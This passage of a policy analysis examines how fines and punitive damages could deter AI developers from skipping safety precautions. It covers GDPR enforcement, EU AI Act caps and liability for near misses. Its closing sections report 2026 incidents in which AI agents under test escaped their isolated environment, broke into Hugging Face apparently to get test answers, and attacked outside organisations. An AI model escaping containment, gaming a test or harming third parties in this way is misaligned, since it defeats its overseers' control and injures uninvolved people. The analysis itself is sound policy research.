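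These percentages are not the probability in Becker's formula, because some complaints concern companies that broke no rule, many breaches never lead to a complaint, and one fine can address a practice that thousands of people complained about. The chance of a fine is also much higher for the largest companies. The Irish Fiscal Council's *Potential windfalls from data protection fines* (2024) lists eight fines on Meta and its services between August 2021 and May 2023, totalling €2.5 billion. Leading AI developers would probably attract similar attention, since there are so few of them.

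Most complaints still cost a company very little. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that 83% of the cross-border complaints sent to Ireland's authority ended in an "amicable resolution", according to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech says Irish association*. A settlement may give the complainant what they wanted, but the company loses nothing by waiting for a complaint before it acts.

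Large cases take years. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened its inquiry into Google's use of location data in February 2020, after consumer groups complained. The inquiry covered conduct from May 2018 to February 2020, and the fine came in September 2026, more than eight years after the conduct began. The inquiry into TikTok's transfers of user data to China took about three and a half years.

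Companies can go to court even before a regulator fines them. Meta challenged an October 2025 draft decision that could lead to a fine of up to €430 million over a single complaint. It lost in May 2026 (The Irish Times, *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine*, 2026).

### How much companies have paid

TheStory.ie's *Billions in data protection fines imposed, just €20 million collected* gives Irish figures released under the country's freedom of information law:

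| Year of the fines | Imposed | Collected so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
| 2022 | just over €1 billion | €17 million |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |
| 2025 | over €530 million | €125,000 |

By September 2026, the fines imposed totaled about €4.5 billion, but companies had paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Most of the money collected came from a single €17 million fine on Meta.

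These companies are not judgment-proof, and the Irish authority considers none of the fines uncollectable. But under Irish law it cannot collect a fine until a court has confirmed it, and an appeal can delay that for years. Many of the Irish cases have been on hold pending a case about WhatsApp, which Ireland fined €225 million in August 2021. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) held only that WhatsApp could challenge an EDPB decision that led to the fine, so a lower court now has to decide whether the challenge is justified. LinkedIn's €310 million fine from October 2024 was still held up by preliminary issues two years later, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026).

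The Irish collection rule should not affect fines on developers of AI models, because the European Commission imposes those fines itself. Long appeals could still delay the fines.

An appeal can also remove a fine altogether. Luxembourg's authority fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 over its targeted advertising. One court upheld the fine in March 2025, but a higher court annulled it a year later because the authority had not properly examined whether Amazon was at least negligent. The EU's Court of Justice had established that requirement only after the fine. The authority must now reassess the case, according to Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026). The AI Act already states the same requirement, so the Commission would know of it before imposing a fine.

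Authorities have an even harder time collecting fines from companies without a European office. Several have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, but DLA Piper notes that Clearview has no presence in the EU and that enforcement remains difficult.

### Have companies changed their behavior?

The Luxembourg authority, CNPD (2026), reports that Amazon complied with its order on targeted advertising before the final court hearing. Amazon was still contesting the fine, which the court then annulled. The order may have mattered more than the fine, or Amazon may have wanted to avoid a second fine.

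TikTok has had more freedom to continue as before. Ireland's regulator fined it €530 million in 2025 and ordered it to suspend its data transfers to China. The courts put both on hold during the appeal, according to the Irish Examiner's *Supreme Court finds for TikTok*. In June 2026 the High Court upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the law, but told the regulator to reconsider the suspension. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that TikTok could therefore keep transferring data in the meantime.

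Meta's eight fines in 21 months are weak evidence that fines don't work, because investigations take so long that a company can receive a second or third fine for things it did before the first. A fair test of repeat offending would count only breaches that began after an earlier fine. That test could take years, since the investigation behind Google's 2026 fine covered conduct only up to early 2020.

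People who work in data protection regard fines as the most effective way to make companies comply, according to noyb. Their view deserves some weight because they see how companies make decisions about compliance. But they also have an interest in holding it, because the threat of a large fine helps them get money and staff from their managers.

The GDPR requires companies to report data breaches to the authorities, and the average number of reports rose by 22% to 443 a day in the year to January 2026. This could be another sign of compliance, but DLA Piper suggests that a rise in cyberattacks, and more attention to them, may explain the increase.

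This evidence is at best correlational. The new rules and fines took effect on the same day in 2018, so comparing companies before and after that date measures the combined effect of both. Comparing countries would come closer to isolating the effect of the fines, because the rules are the same in Slovakia and the Netherlands while the share of cases that end in a fine differs by a factor of more than 200. But Slovak fines are tiny, and an authority may fine more often because companies in its country behave worse.

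Other obvious tests have similar problems. If a company's share price falls after a fine, investors expect it to lose money, perhaps because it will have to change its business, but the fall doesn't show whether the company has become more careful. If its competitors then improve their practices, they may fear a fine themselves, or they may have learned from the decision what the law requires.

The record therefore allows two readings. The first is that fines have made data protection a matter for company boards. A possible fine of 4% of turnover is too large for directors to leave to junior staff, and they have to plan for it long before anyone collects it. Some directors may also worry about their own liability. The Dutch authority has said it would investigate whether Clearview's directors are personally responsible for the company's breaches, and noyb filed a criminal complaint against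 Clearview's managers in Austria in October 2025.

On the second reading, fines come so rarely and so late that a large company can treat them as a cost of doing business. Each reading is probably right about different rules. A company has little reason to risk a fine by answering customers' requests late, because answering on time costs little. It has much more reason to defend a practice that earns billions, and it keeps earning that revenue while it appeals. This suggests that AI developers would file their safety reports on time but might still resist a rule that delayed a $5 billion release.

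### Would a higher cap make a difference?

Meta's fine was 30% of the maximum and Google's was 3%. This might suggest that the cap matters less than how likely and how quick a fine is, but the example developer's figures support only part of that conclusion.

Suppose the Commission treated the developer as harshly as Ireland treated Meta, and fined it 30% of the AI Act's cap, or $360 million. If the chance of a fine is 50% and the developer pays eight years after the breach, then at a 10% yearly return the expected penalty is worth

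$360 million × 0.5 / 1.1⁸ = $84 million

at the time of the breach. The developer saves $600 million a year by skipping its precautions. The next table shows how much different reforms would help:

| Change | Expected penalty at the time of the breach |
|---|---|
| No change | $84 million |
| Payment after two years instead of eight | $149 million |
| A certain fine instead of a 50% chance | $168 million |
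| Double the cap, with the fine still at 30% of it | $168 million |
| Double the cap, with the fine still at $360 million | $84 million |
| A fine at the full 3% cap | $280 million |
| A fine at the full 3% cap, after two years | $496 million |
| A fine at the full 3% cap, certain and after two years | $992 million |

Doubling the cap would help as much as making a fine certain if the Commission calculated fines as a share of the cap, as the EDPB's guidelines do, but it would have no effect if the Commission kept imposing the same amounts. Faster payment helps less than either change in this calculation, which counts only one year's savings. A slow case may let the developer skip its precautions for several years.

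No single change in the table makes the precautions worth their cost to the developer. An authority that fined as rarely and slowly as data-protection authorities do would deter breaches most effectively by setting fines closer to the existing cap and catching more breaches. Once it imposed the maximum fine within two years, the cap would become the obstacle, because the developer would still save money by skipping the precautions unless the chance of a fine was above about 60%.

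## Is revenue the right base for a fine on an AI developer?

A fine deters a breach when it exceeds what the company expects to gain, and revenue is only loosely related to that gain. A 3% cap lets the European Commission impose a large fine on a conglomerate, but too small a fine on a specialist like the example developer and almost none on a well-funded company without sales. Revenue is easy to observe, which is a good reason to use it but doesn't justify using it alone.

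### How revenue distorts fines

*The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* (Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo, 2013) describes three problems with how authorities fine cartels. The first comes from caps on total revenue. If two companies commit the same breach, the one that also sells other products has the higher cap. Suppose the example developer and a conglomerate with $400 billion in revenue each save $600 million by skipping the same precautions. The Commission could fine the conglomerate up to $12 billion and the example developer only $1.2 billion.

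Under Becker's formula, both companies should get the same fine, because a $600 million saving is worth no more to a rich company than to a poor one. Reding's complaint about "pocket money" is right only if larger companies also gain more from breaking the rule, as they often do. But the specialist's low cap is a bigger problem than the conglomerate's high one, because the Commission can fine a company less than its cap but not more.

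The second problem is that fines proportional to revenue can raise prices. A company normally keeps selling until the revenue from one more sale, *R*′, only just covers the cost of that sale, *c*. If it expects to lose a share *s* of its revenue to fines, it stops sooner, at the point where

*R*′ = *c* / (1 − *s*)

The expected fine therefore acts like a higher cost. In one of the paper's simulations, a cartel has a 40% chance of a fine worth 30% of its revenue, so the expected fine, *s*, is 12% of revenue. The cartel raises its price from 65 to about 67, and customers lose 11% of the benefit they would otherwise get from buying the product. For a developer with a 50% chance of a 3% fine, *s* is 1.5%, and the same economic model gives a price increase of about 0.35%, which is too small to matter much. If an AI model cost nothing to run, the price would not rise, because the price that maximizes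 revenue would also maximize profit.

The third problem, which is more serious for AI, is that companies with equal profits can have very different revenues, so they pay different fines for the same illegal gain. Among companies that the Commission had fined for price-fixing, Bageri and colleagues found that Nippon Electric Glass had revenue of 5.8 times its profit and Panasonic 117.4 times. A fine of 1% of revenue would cost the first company about 6% of a year's profit and the second more than a whole year's profit. This twentyfold difference is between the two extremes of a small sample, and the figures seem to cover the companies' ordinary profits rather than what they earned from price-fixing.

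AI developers can differ in the same way. Suppose one sells subscriptions worth $40 billion a year and spends $36 billion, mostly on computing. A second licenses an equally capable model to cloud companies, which run it themselves. This developer receives $5 billion a year in fees and spends $1 billion. Both make a profit of $4 billion, but the maximum fine is $1.2 billion for the first and $150 million for the second. If each saves $600 million by skipping the same tests and has a 50% chance of the maximum fine, on average the first breaks even and the second gains $525 million.

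Article 101 uses revenue only to set the cap, so the importance of the last two problems depends on how the Commission calculates its fines. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, was €120 million, for the social network X. According to Euronews (2025), the Commission added up €45 million, €40 million and €35 million for three separate breaches. If it does the same with AI developers, revenue will affect only the fines that reach the cap. If it instead uses a method like the one for data protection, where the starting amount is a share of the cap, revenue will affect every fine.

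### Does the whole group's revenue count?

VoxEU points out that a company might split up its business to lower the cap on its fines. A conglomerate could do this easily if the Commission could count only the revenue of the subsidiary that supplies the model.

The AI Act doesn't settle whether a fine should be based on the developer's own turnover or that of its whole corporate group. Article 101, on fines for AI models, as published by the European Commission, refers to the "annual total worldwide turnover" of "providers", the Act's word for developers. It doesn't mention groups or "undertakings", the term in EU competition law for a business that may consist of several companies. Article 99, on fines for AI products, does base them on the turnover of an "undertaking", according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. A developer could argue that legislators deliberately chose a narrower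 word for models. The European Commission's procedural regulation of July 2026 doesn't define turnover either.

The ruling on the Danish furniture retailer gives the Commission some support. But the Court of Justice relied on a passage in the GDPR's preamble that links "undertaking" to competition law, according to *ECJ decides on upper limit for fines for data protection violations* (2025) by the law firm Noerr. Noerr expects the ruling to matter for the AI Act as well because the Act's provisions on fines are similar, though the firm doesn't distinguish between Articles 99 and 101.

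The fine on X is a closer precedent, because the Digital Services Act also applies to a "provider". The Commission decided that this word can cover several companies and even their controlling shareholder. It addressed the decision to X's European subsidiary, two holding companies and Elon Musk (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*).

It is less clear whose revenue the Commission used. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) quotes the decision as basing the fine on the revenue of either the "single economic unit" under Musk's ultimate control or the holding company X Holdings. The Commission apparently didn't have to choose, since the fine was well below the 6% cap. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reports that the Commission did not base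 the fine on the revenue of Musk's wider business empire.

One of the holding companies, X.AI Holdings, has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. It argues that legislators never authorized the Commission to treat related companies as one provider, according to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026). The United States has applied to support X and Musk in two related cases, partly because it objects to holding shareholders responsible for a company's conduct.

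The Commission will therefore probably count the whole group's revenue under Article 101, but no court has confirmed that it may. The case against counting a company's revenue is strongest when the company merely has the same owner as the developer, as a rocket manufacturer might, and much weaker when it is a parent that pays for the developer's computing and decides when to release a model. In the Danish case, the Court's adviser wanted to count group turnover only where the parent had been involved in the breach. Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups* reports that the Court did not adopt that condition, and questions whether the result is fair to subsidiaries with independent boards.

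### Developers whose revenue is misleading

The companies in this table are invented. The last column shows the largest saving the maximum fine could cancel out if the company had a 50% chance of paying it.

| Developer | Revenue that sets the cap | Largest EU fine | Saving it could cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conglomerate, whole group counted | $400 billion | $12 billion | $6 billion |
| The same conglomerate, only its AI subsidiary counted | $5 billion | $150 million | $75 million |
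| Specialist that has just grown from $8 billion to $40 billion in a year | $8 billion | $240 million | $120 million |
| Company with $2 billion in funding and no revenue | none | €15 million | €7.5 million |

Only the conglomerate faces a cap high enough to deter a release worth $5 billion, and only if the whole group's revenue counts. Otherwise, its maximum fine is one-eightieth as large.

The cap lags behind the specialist's growth. The Commission could fine it at most $240 million if it decided this year, but up to $1.2 billion if it decided next year. That would give the Commission a reason to wait, even though faster decisions normally make fines more effective. Basing the cap on the latest twelve months of revenue would remove most of that reason.

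A fine would do little to deter the company without revenue. If skipping tests on a new model saved it $50 million, it would still gain money even if it were certain to pay the €15 million fine. For AI products, its maximum fine could be zero, because Article 99 caps fines for small companies at the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, and it has no turnover. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* gives the limits for small companies as fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A laboratory with 200 staff and billions in the bank could therefore qualify through its low turnover, unless the law also counted a large shareholder's figures.

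New York has also moved to a revenue test. The bill in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) covered companies that had trained an advanced model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. Morrison Foerster notes that a later amendment replaced this test with a threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue. A laboratory without sales is now exempt from the duties of a large developer, however much it spends on training.

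The European Commission can fine a developer that gives its model away, because Article 101 of the EU AI Act applies to providers and the Act's definition of a provider includes one that supplies a model "free of charge". If the developer belongs to a conglomerate, the group's sales of advertising or phones may set the cap. If it has no other business, the maximum is €15 million, even though a popular free model can bring it users, staff and investment. A developer that trains a dangerous model but never puts it on the market is probably not a provider, so the Commission couldn't fine it under Article 101.

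### Penalties based on the cost of training

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have based penalties on the cost of training a model, not on revenue. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30% for a later one, calculated at average market prices for cloud computing.

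For a $1 billion training run, the first penalty could be $100 million. That is a twelfth of the example developer's EU cap and would not deter the developer from saving $600 million. But for a company without revenue, $100 million is more than five times the EU maximum of €15 million. Ten percent of the training cost exceeds 3% of revenue when training costs more than 30% of a year's revenue, or $12 billion for the example developer.

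Training cost has another advantage over revenue, since it roughly tracks a model's size and, less reliably, how capable and dangerous it might be. But it becomes less useful as computing gets cheaper and developers learn to train good models for less. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. If the small model cost $5 million to train, a penalty of 10% of that cost would be $500,000, even if the model was almost as dangerous as the large one.

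New York's bill counted only the cost of the "final training run" and let the developer assess that cost itself, within reason, so a developer could have lowered the figure by moving work into earlier experiments or later adjustments. California's current law is harder to avoid this way because later modifications count toward whether a model is large enough to be covered, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

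SB 1047 had a larger weakness than its choice of base. The state could collect these penalties only if the violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped a test without causing such harm or danger would usually have paid nothing, so the law would have lost much of the advantage of fining conduct before a disaster. The bill did usefully guard against the kind of splitting that VoxEU describes, by letting courts hold related companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to unreasonably avoid liability and the state could not otherwise have collected.

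### Other bases

The next table compares the alternatives with the 3% cap. The rates are only illustrations, and a legislature could choose others.

| Base | What it measures | How a developer could lower it | When it exceeds 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of training cost | Size of the model | Moving computing outside the run that counts | Training costs more than 30% of yearly revenue |
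| 3% of valuation | Profits that investors expect | Delaying a funding round that would raise its value | Valuation is more than a year's revenue |
| 3% of funds raised | Money investors have supplied | Borrowing, or accepting computing instead of cash | Funds are more than a year's revenue |
| Twice the gain from the breach | What the company saved or earned by it | Understating the cost of a test or the value of an early release | Gain is more than 1.5% of revenue |
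| $1 million a day | Length of the breach | Making a token change and claiming to comply | After 1,200 days for the example developer |
| $1 million per violation | Number of breaches | Arguing that many failures are one violation | Above 1,200 violations for the example developer |

Fines based on valuation would be much larger for young companies than fines based on revenue. A fine of 3% of OpenAI's $300 billion valuation in March 2025 would have been $9 billion, compared with $111 million for 3% of its revenue the previous year. But OpenAI was losing money and might have had to raise the $9 billion from new investors, who would pay less for shares in a company that owed such a large fine. A fine could instead be based on the funds a company has raised, which are closer to what it can pay, although it may already have spent them.

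Daily penalties and fixed sums require no information about a developer's finances. But daily penalties are poorly suited to cases where a developer skips a test before a release, because the developer gets much of the benefit at launch.

Fixed sums have some theoretical support. Katsoulacos, Motchenkova and Ulph (2015), in *Penalizing Cartels*, compared four bases for cartel fines and ranked revenue last. Fixed fines and fines based on profit did equally well in their model, because neither gives a cartel a reason to change its price. Fines based on the overcharge did best, because they discourage the price increase that harms customers. The closest equivalent for AI would be a fine that grew with the added risk, but nobody can measure that risk reliably. The cost of the precautions a developer omitted is easier to estimate, and it also rises as the developer omits more of them.

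Bageri and colleagues would prefer to abolish caps, but if that is politically impossible they recommend a cap based on the gain or the harm, as in the United States. US federal law limits a company's cartel fine to $100 million, twice the gain or twice the victims' loss, whichever is greatest. For the example developer, a cap of twice the gain would equal its present cap of $1.2 billion if it saved $600 million, but would be $10 billion if it gained $5 billion by releasing early. In both cases the company would break even at a 50% chance of being fined. At a 25% chance, the cap would have to be four times the gain for the company to break even.

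The EU could add other measures to its existing cap without losing the simplicity of using revenue. The maximum fine could be the highest of 3% of revenue, 10% of the cost of training the model and four times the gain. The Commission would need to estimate the gain only when it wanted to impose a larger fine than the other two measures allowed, so most cases would be no harder than now. In the largest cases, developers would probably contest the estimate for years, and a start-up might be unable to pay even the $100 million based on its training costs. The Commission would still have to keep each fine proportionate, but it would no longer be limited to €15 million when fining a company that had billions in the bank but no sales.

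## Can companies be made to pay for near misses?

A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe can usually pay for a small accident. Some small accidents are near misses, which do little or moderate harm but show that something much worse was possible. If the same precautions prevent both near misses and catastrophes, a court could make a catastrophe less likely by charging enough for each near miss that the developer takes those precautions. For the example developer, about $6.7 billion per near miss would be enough. But this works only if near misses are fairly common and courts can estimate the risk of catastrophe they reveal, and American law would probably have to change first.

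### Weil's punitive damages

Courts sometimes add punitive damages to a victim's compensation to punish the company or deter others. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes using them to charge developers for catastrophes that could have happened but did not. Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate, so courts should collect the money earlier, in smaller cases linked to the same danger.

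Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. Its developer presumably thought the system was safe, but could not have been sure that any failure would be so limited. If releasing the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, Weil would add punitive damages equal to a millionth of the harm of extinction.

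The formula in Weil's post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* divides this charge among the people who sue:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*S* is the punitive award in one victim's case, and *N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. *C*ₚ is the victim's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total harm the developer should have expected to cause and could pay for. The last fraction gives more weight to accidents closely linked to the catastrophe. *E*ₚ is 1 if precautions that halve this kind of accident also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. *E*ₐ is the average of this value across all the accidents the developer might have to pay for.

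Suppose the example developer has a near miss once in 10 years without its precautions and once in 100 years with them. The precautions then prevent 0.09 near misses a year, so they are worth their cost to the company if each near miss costs it at least

$600 million / 0.09 = $6.7 billion

This is about a ninth of the company's assets. Damages for the catastrophe itself would have to be a hundred times larger, because the catastrophe is a hundred times rarer than a near miss.

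Weil's formula gives a higher figure. Without precautions, the expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion a year. If each near miss does $100 million of damage, the expected damage from near misses is $10 million a year, so one near miss does ten years' worth. The precautions reduce both risks by nine-tenths, so the last fraction is 1 and the award is

$1 billion × ($100 million / $10 million) × 1 = $10 billion

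At that price, the precautions save the company $900 million a year, exactly what they are worth to society.

A court could easily get this wrong. Weil defines *C*ₜ as expected harm, but suggests courts could estimate it from the harm the system actually did. If the system had caused only one accident, *C*ₚ and *C*ₜ would be equal and the award would be $1 billion. The company would owe that only in the one year in ten when it had a near miss, so the precautions would save it just $99 million a year.

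### Hanson's simpler formula

The economist Robin Hanson had already suggested something similar in a blog post, *Foom Liability*. "Foom" refers to a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson thinks this is less likely than many others do, but wants a policy that imposes little burden if the risk is low and is useful if it is high. The scenario requires so many things to go wrong together that there should be many near misses for every catastrophe. For instance, an AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape but lack the ability to do much damage.

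Hanson would make owners strictly liable, as the law already does for people who use dynamite or keep tigers, and set the damages at

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ

*H* is the harm to victims, and legislators choose *M* and *F*. Because of *M*, even a harmless near miss costs something. *N*, which Weil defines differently, counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. These are self-improvement, acting as an agent, a wide range of tasks, deliberate deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, a large change in the AI's values, fighting the owner for control, and stealing other people's property.

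If *M* and *H* are both $100 million and *F* is 2, a near miss that meets five conditions costs the company $6.4 billion, slightly too little to make the example developer take its precautions. A sixth condition doubles the damages to $12.8 billion, so lawyers would fight hard over whether an AI had "deceived" anyone. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil objects that many of the conditions are matters of degree and that there is little reason to weight them equally. Hanson's formula limits what a jury has to decide, but the amount it produces may have little to do with how likely a catastrophe was. Weil would accept a simple formula written by legislators if somebody found one that tracked the risk well enough.

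Weil would put part of the money into a fund for AI safety instead of giving it all to the victims, and Hanson would spread most of it more widely. This seems sensible, because a company that could collect $10 billion for being hacked might not try hard to keep hackers out.

### When near misses are rare, or only look rare

Some catastrophes might come without warning, because an AI system capable enough to do enormous damage might also be capable enough to avoid being caught in anything smaller. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that punitive damages would not reduce such risks. But Weil told AXRP that punitive damages depend on developers expecting that a near miss will probably happen before a catastrophe, not on many near misses happening. If that expectation makes developers careful enough, they might never have to pay.

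Rare near misses also bring back the judgment-proof problem, because the rarer they are, the larger the award for each one must be, until the company can't pay it. With an expected harm of $1 billion a year and assets of $60 billion, the example developer can pay Weil's full award only if it has a near miss at least once every 60 years.

A developer could also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it might train a model to avoid the particular mistakes that lead to lawsuits but leave the underlying fault in place. If this made the example developer's near misses ten times rarer and courts still awarded $10 billion, the company's expected payments would fall from $1 billion to $100 million a year, though society would be hardly any safer.

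Weil told AXRP that this is a real worry. The formula is meant to counter it by raising the punitive award per accident as accidents become rarer. In this example, the award would rise to $100 billion, which would keep the expected payment at $1 billion a year if the company could pay in full. But the company has only $60 billion, so its expected payment would fall to $600 million a year. It could therefore save $400 million a year by suppressing the symptoms, even if courts applied the formula perfectly.

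Hiding accidents would save money in the same way. An accident is harder to hide when the AI has harmed an outsider who knows about it, but the developer may still be the only one who knows the cause.

### Can a jury estimate the risk of a catastrophe?

The hardest quantity to estimate is *N*, the expected harm from disasters that nobody could pay for. Weil wants juries to ask what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated when the company trained or released the system. Experts would test whether the model could cause particular disasters and how likely it was to do so. Adding up the results would give a minimum for *N*, since the tests would miss some dangers.

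Estimates of the expected harm could vary enormously. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, and courts use somewhat lower figures. At $10 million each, the lives of eight billion people are worth $80,000 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is then $80 billion of expected harm, more than the example developer owns, while a one-in-a-billion chance is $80 million, far too little to affect its decision. No test of an AI model can reliably distinguish between these two probabilities.

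Weil replies that juries don't have to be accurate. They already put a dollar value on pain, and a developer will base its level of care on the average award. Errors therefore cancel out unless juries consistently award too much or too little. His argument is reasonable for moderate errors, but not for very large ones, because a company can't pay more than it has. If one jury in ten awarded $100 billion and the other nine awarded nothing, the average award would be $10 billion. The example developer would pay only $6 billion on average, which is less than the $6.7 billion needed.

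Trout (2024) is more pessimistic in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. Trout expects courts to improvise their estimates and ignore much of what experts know. Trout also doubts that anyone will find accidents clearly linked to a catastrophe. A developer would learn little about what to fix from an occasional, unpredictable award, so it might decide that spending on lawyers is safer than spending on precautions. Trout would rather charge developers a fee in advance, based on surveys of experts, with the government as insurer.

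Weil thinks direct regulation demands even more of officials, who have to know both how large the risk is and what to do about it, whereas liability leaves the second question to the developer. But some precautions don't require a precise estimate of the risk. A legislator can require developers to protect dangerous models from thieves without knowing whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in a billion.

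Weil's approach also depends on how likely the developer thinks a catastrophe is. Managers who think AI catastrophes are a fantasy will expect few near misses and small awards. Weil would therefore require developers to buy insurance, so that a more cautious company, the insurer, also had to assess the risk.

### Limits in American law

Juries can currently award punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Weil would remove this condition, because a developer can meet ordinary standards of care and still impose an enormous risk on others. Weil also wants courts to treat advanced AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, which would make developers strictly liable. Without strict liability, a victim usually has to identify a reasonable precaution the developer failed to take, and courts rarely accept that not building the system was such a precaution.

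The US Constitution limits punitive damages as well. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards far above nine times the compensation would be acceptable. In 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all the victims of an imagined catastrophe would be outside it. For a near miss that did $100 million of damage, punitive damages of nine times the compensation would be $900 million. With damages at that level, the example developer's precautions would save it only $81 million a year.

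Weil does not expect judges to remove these obstacles. Polinsky and Shavell argued long ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance of escaping liability, and courts did not follow them. State legislators could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. A statute might also ease the constitutional problem, since one of the Supreme Court's concerns is that companies should know in advance what they might have to pay. Advance notice would also help deterrence, because a developer can't respond to a rule that a court announces only after the first accident. The limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would remain the more serious problem, and it is uncertain whether the Court would relax it for AI.

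### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, and the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations.

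The known damage was modest. The agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face, but the platform said its other customer-facing services were unaffected. California alleges that OpenAI's agents had also uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a library of shared software, in May and June. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for several days in May.

These incidents are close to what Weil had in mind, since the agents did something their developers had not intended and could have chosen a more sensitive target. They also provide some evidence on the objections. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, so warnings seem to be common, at least with current models. But it had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If each incident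 could cost a developer billions of dollars, it would have even more reason to keep quiet.

The right weight for these break-ins in the formula is harder to determine. OpenAI responded by isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and monitoring more closely. Those measures would also help contain an agent attempting something far worse. They would do less to reduce a model's willingness to break rules, which could still cause harm after release, when customers connect the model to the internet themselves. The weight should therefore probably be well above 0 but below 1.

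### What California is asking for

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little oversight. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing the state's investigation. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.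 No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

California is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every proven violation of its Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face found in its logs, the total would be $88 million. To reach $6.7 billion, the state would have to prove about 1.3 million violations.

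A court could conceivably reach that number. California courts have sometimes counted a misleading statement once for every person it reached, and ChatGPT almost certainly has more than 1.3 million users in the state. But such a penalty would depend on how many people OpenAI had misled, not on how dangerous its tests were. An equally reckless developer with few customers, or one that had made no promises, would pay much less.

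Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices. The profits may be hard to identify, since a test earns nothing by itself. A court order to change the tests could matter more than the penalties, particularly if it required expensive precautions that OpenAI would not otherwise take.

The next table applies these sums to the example developer, assuming that the developer pays once for each near miss and that its precautions prevent 0.09 near misses a year. The table leaves out compensation for victims.

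| Payment for each near miss | Amount | What the precautions would save each year |
|---|---|---|
| California's penalties, 80 violations | $400,000 | $36,000 |
| California's penalties, 17,600 violations | $88 million | $7.9 million |
| Punitive damages at nine times a $100 million loss | $900 million | $81 million |
| Largest EU fine | $1.2 billion | $108 million |
| Least that makes the precautions worth their cost | $6.7 billion | $600 million |
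| Weil's formula | $10 billion | $900 million |

### Does EU law apply to a test?

The EU's largest fine looks weak in this table because the calculation assumes that the European Commission acts only after a near miss, although Article 101 doesn't require one. In practice, though, accidents do attract the Commission's attention. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for information about the break-ins and may open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers.

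OpenAI and Anthropic might owe nothing, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not cover such testing and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports both arguments and says the Commission compares the escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

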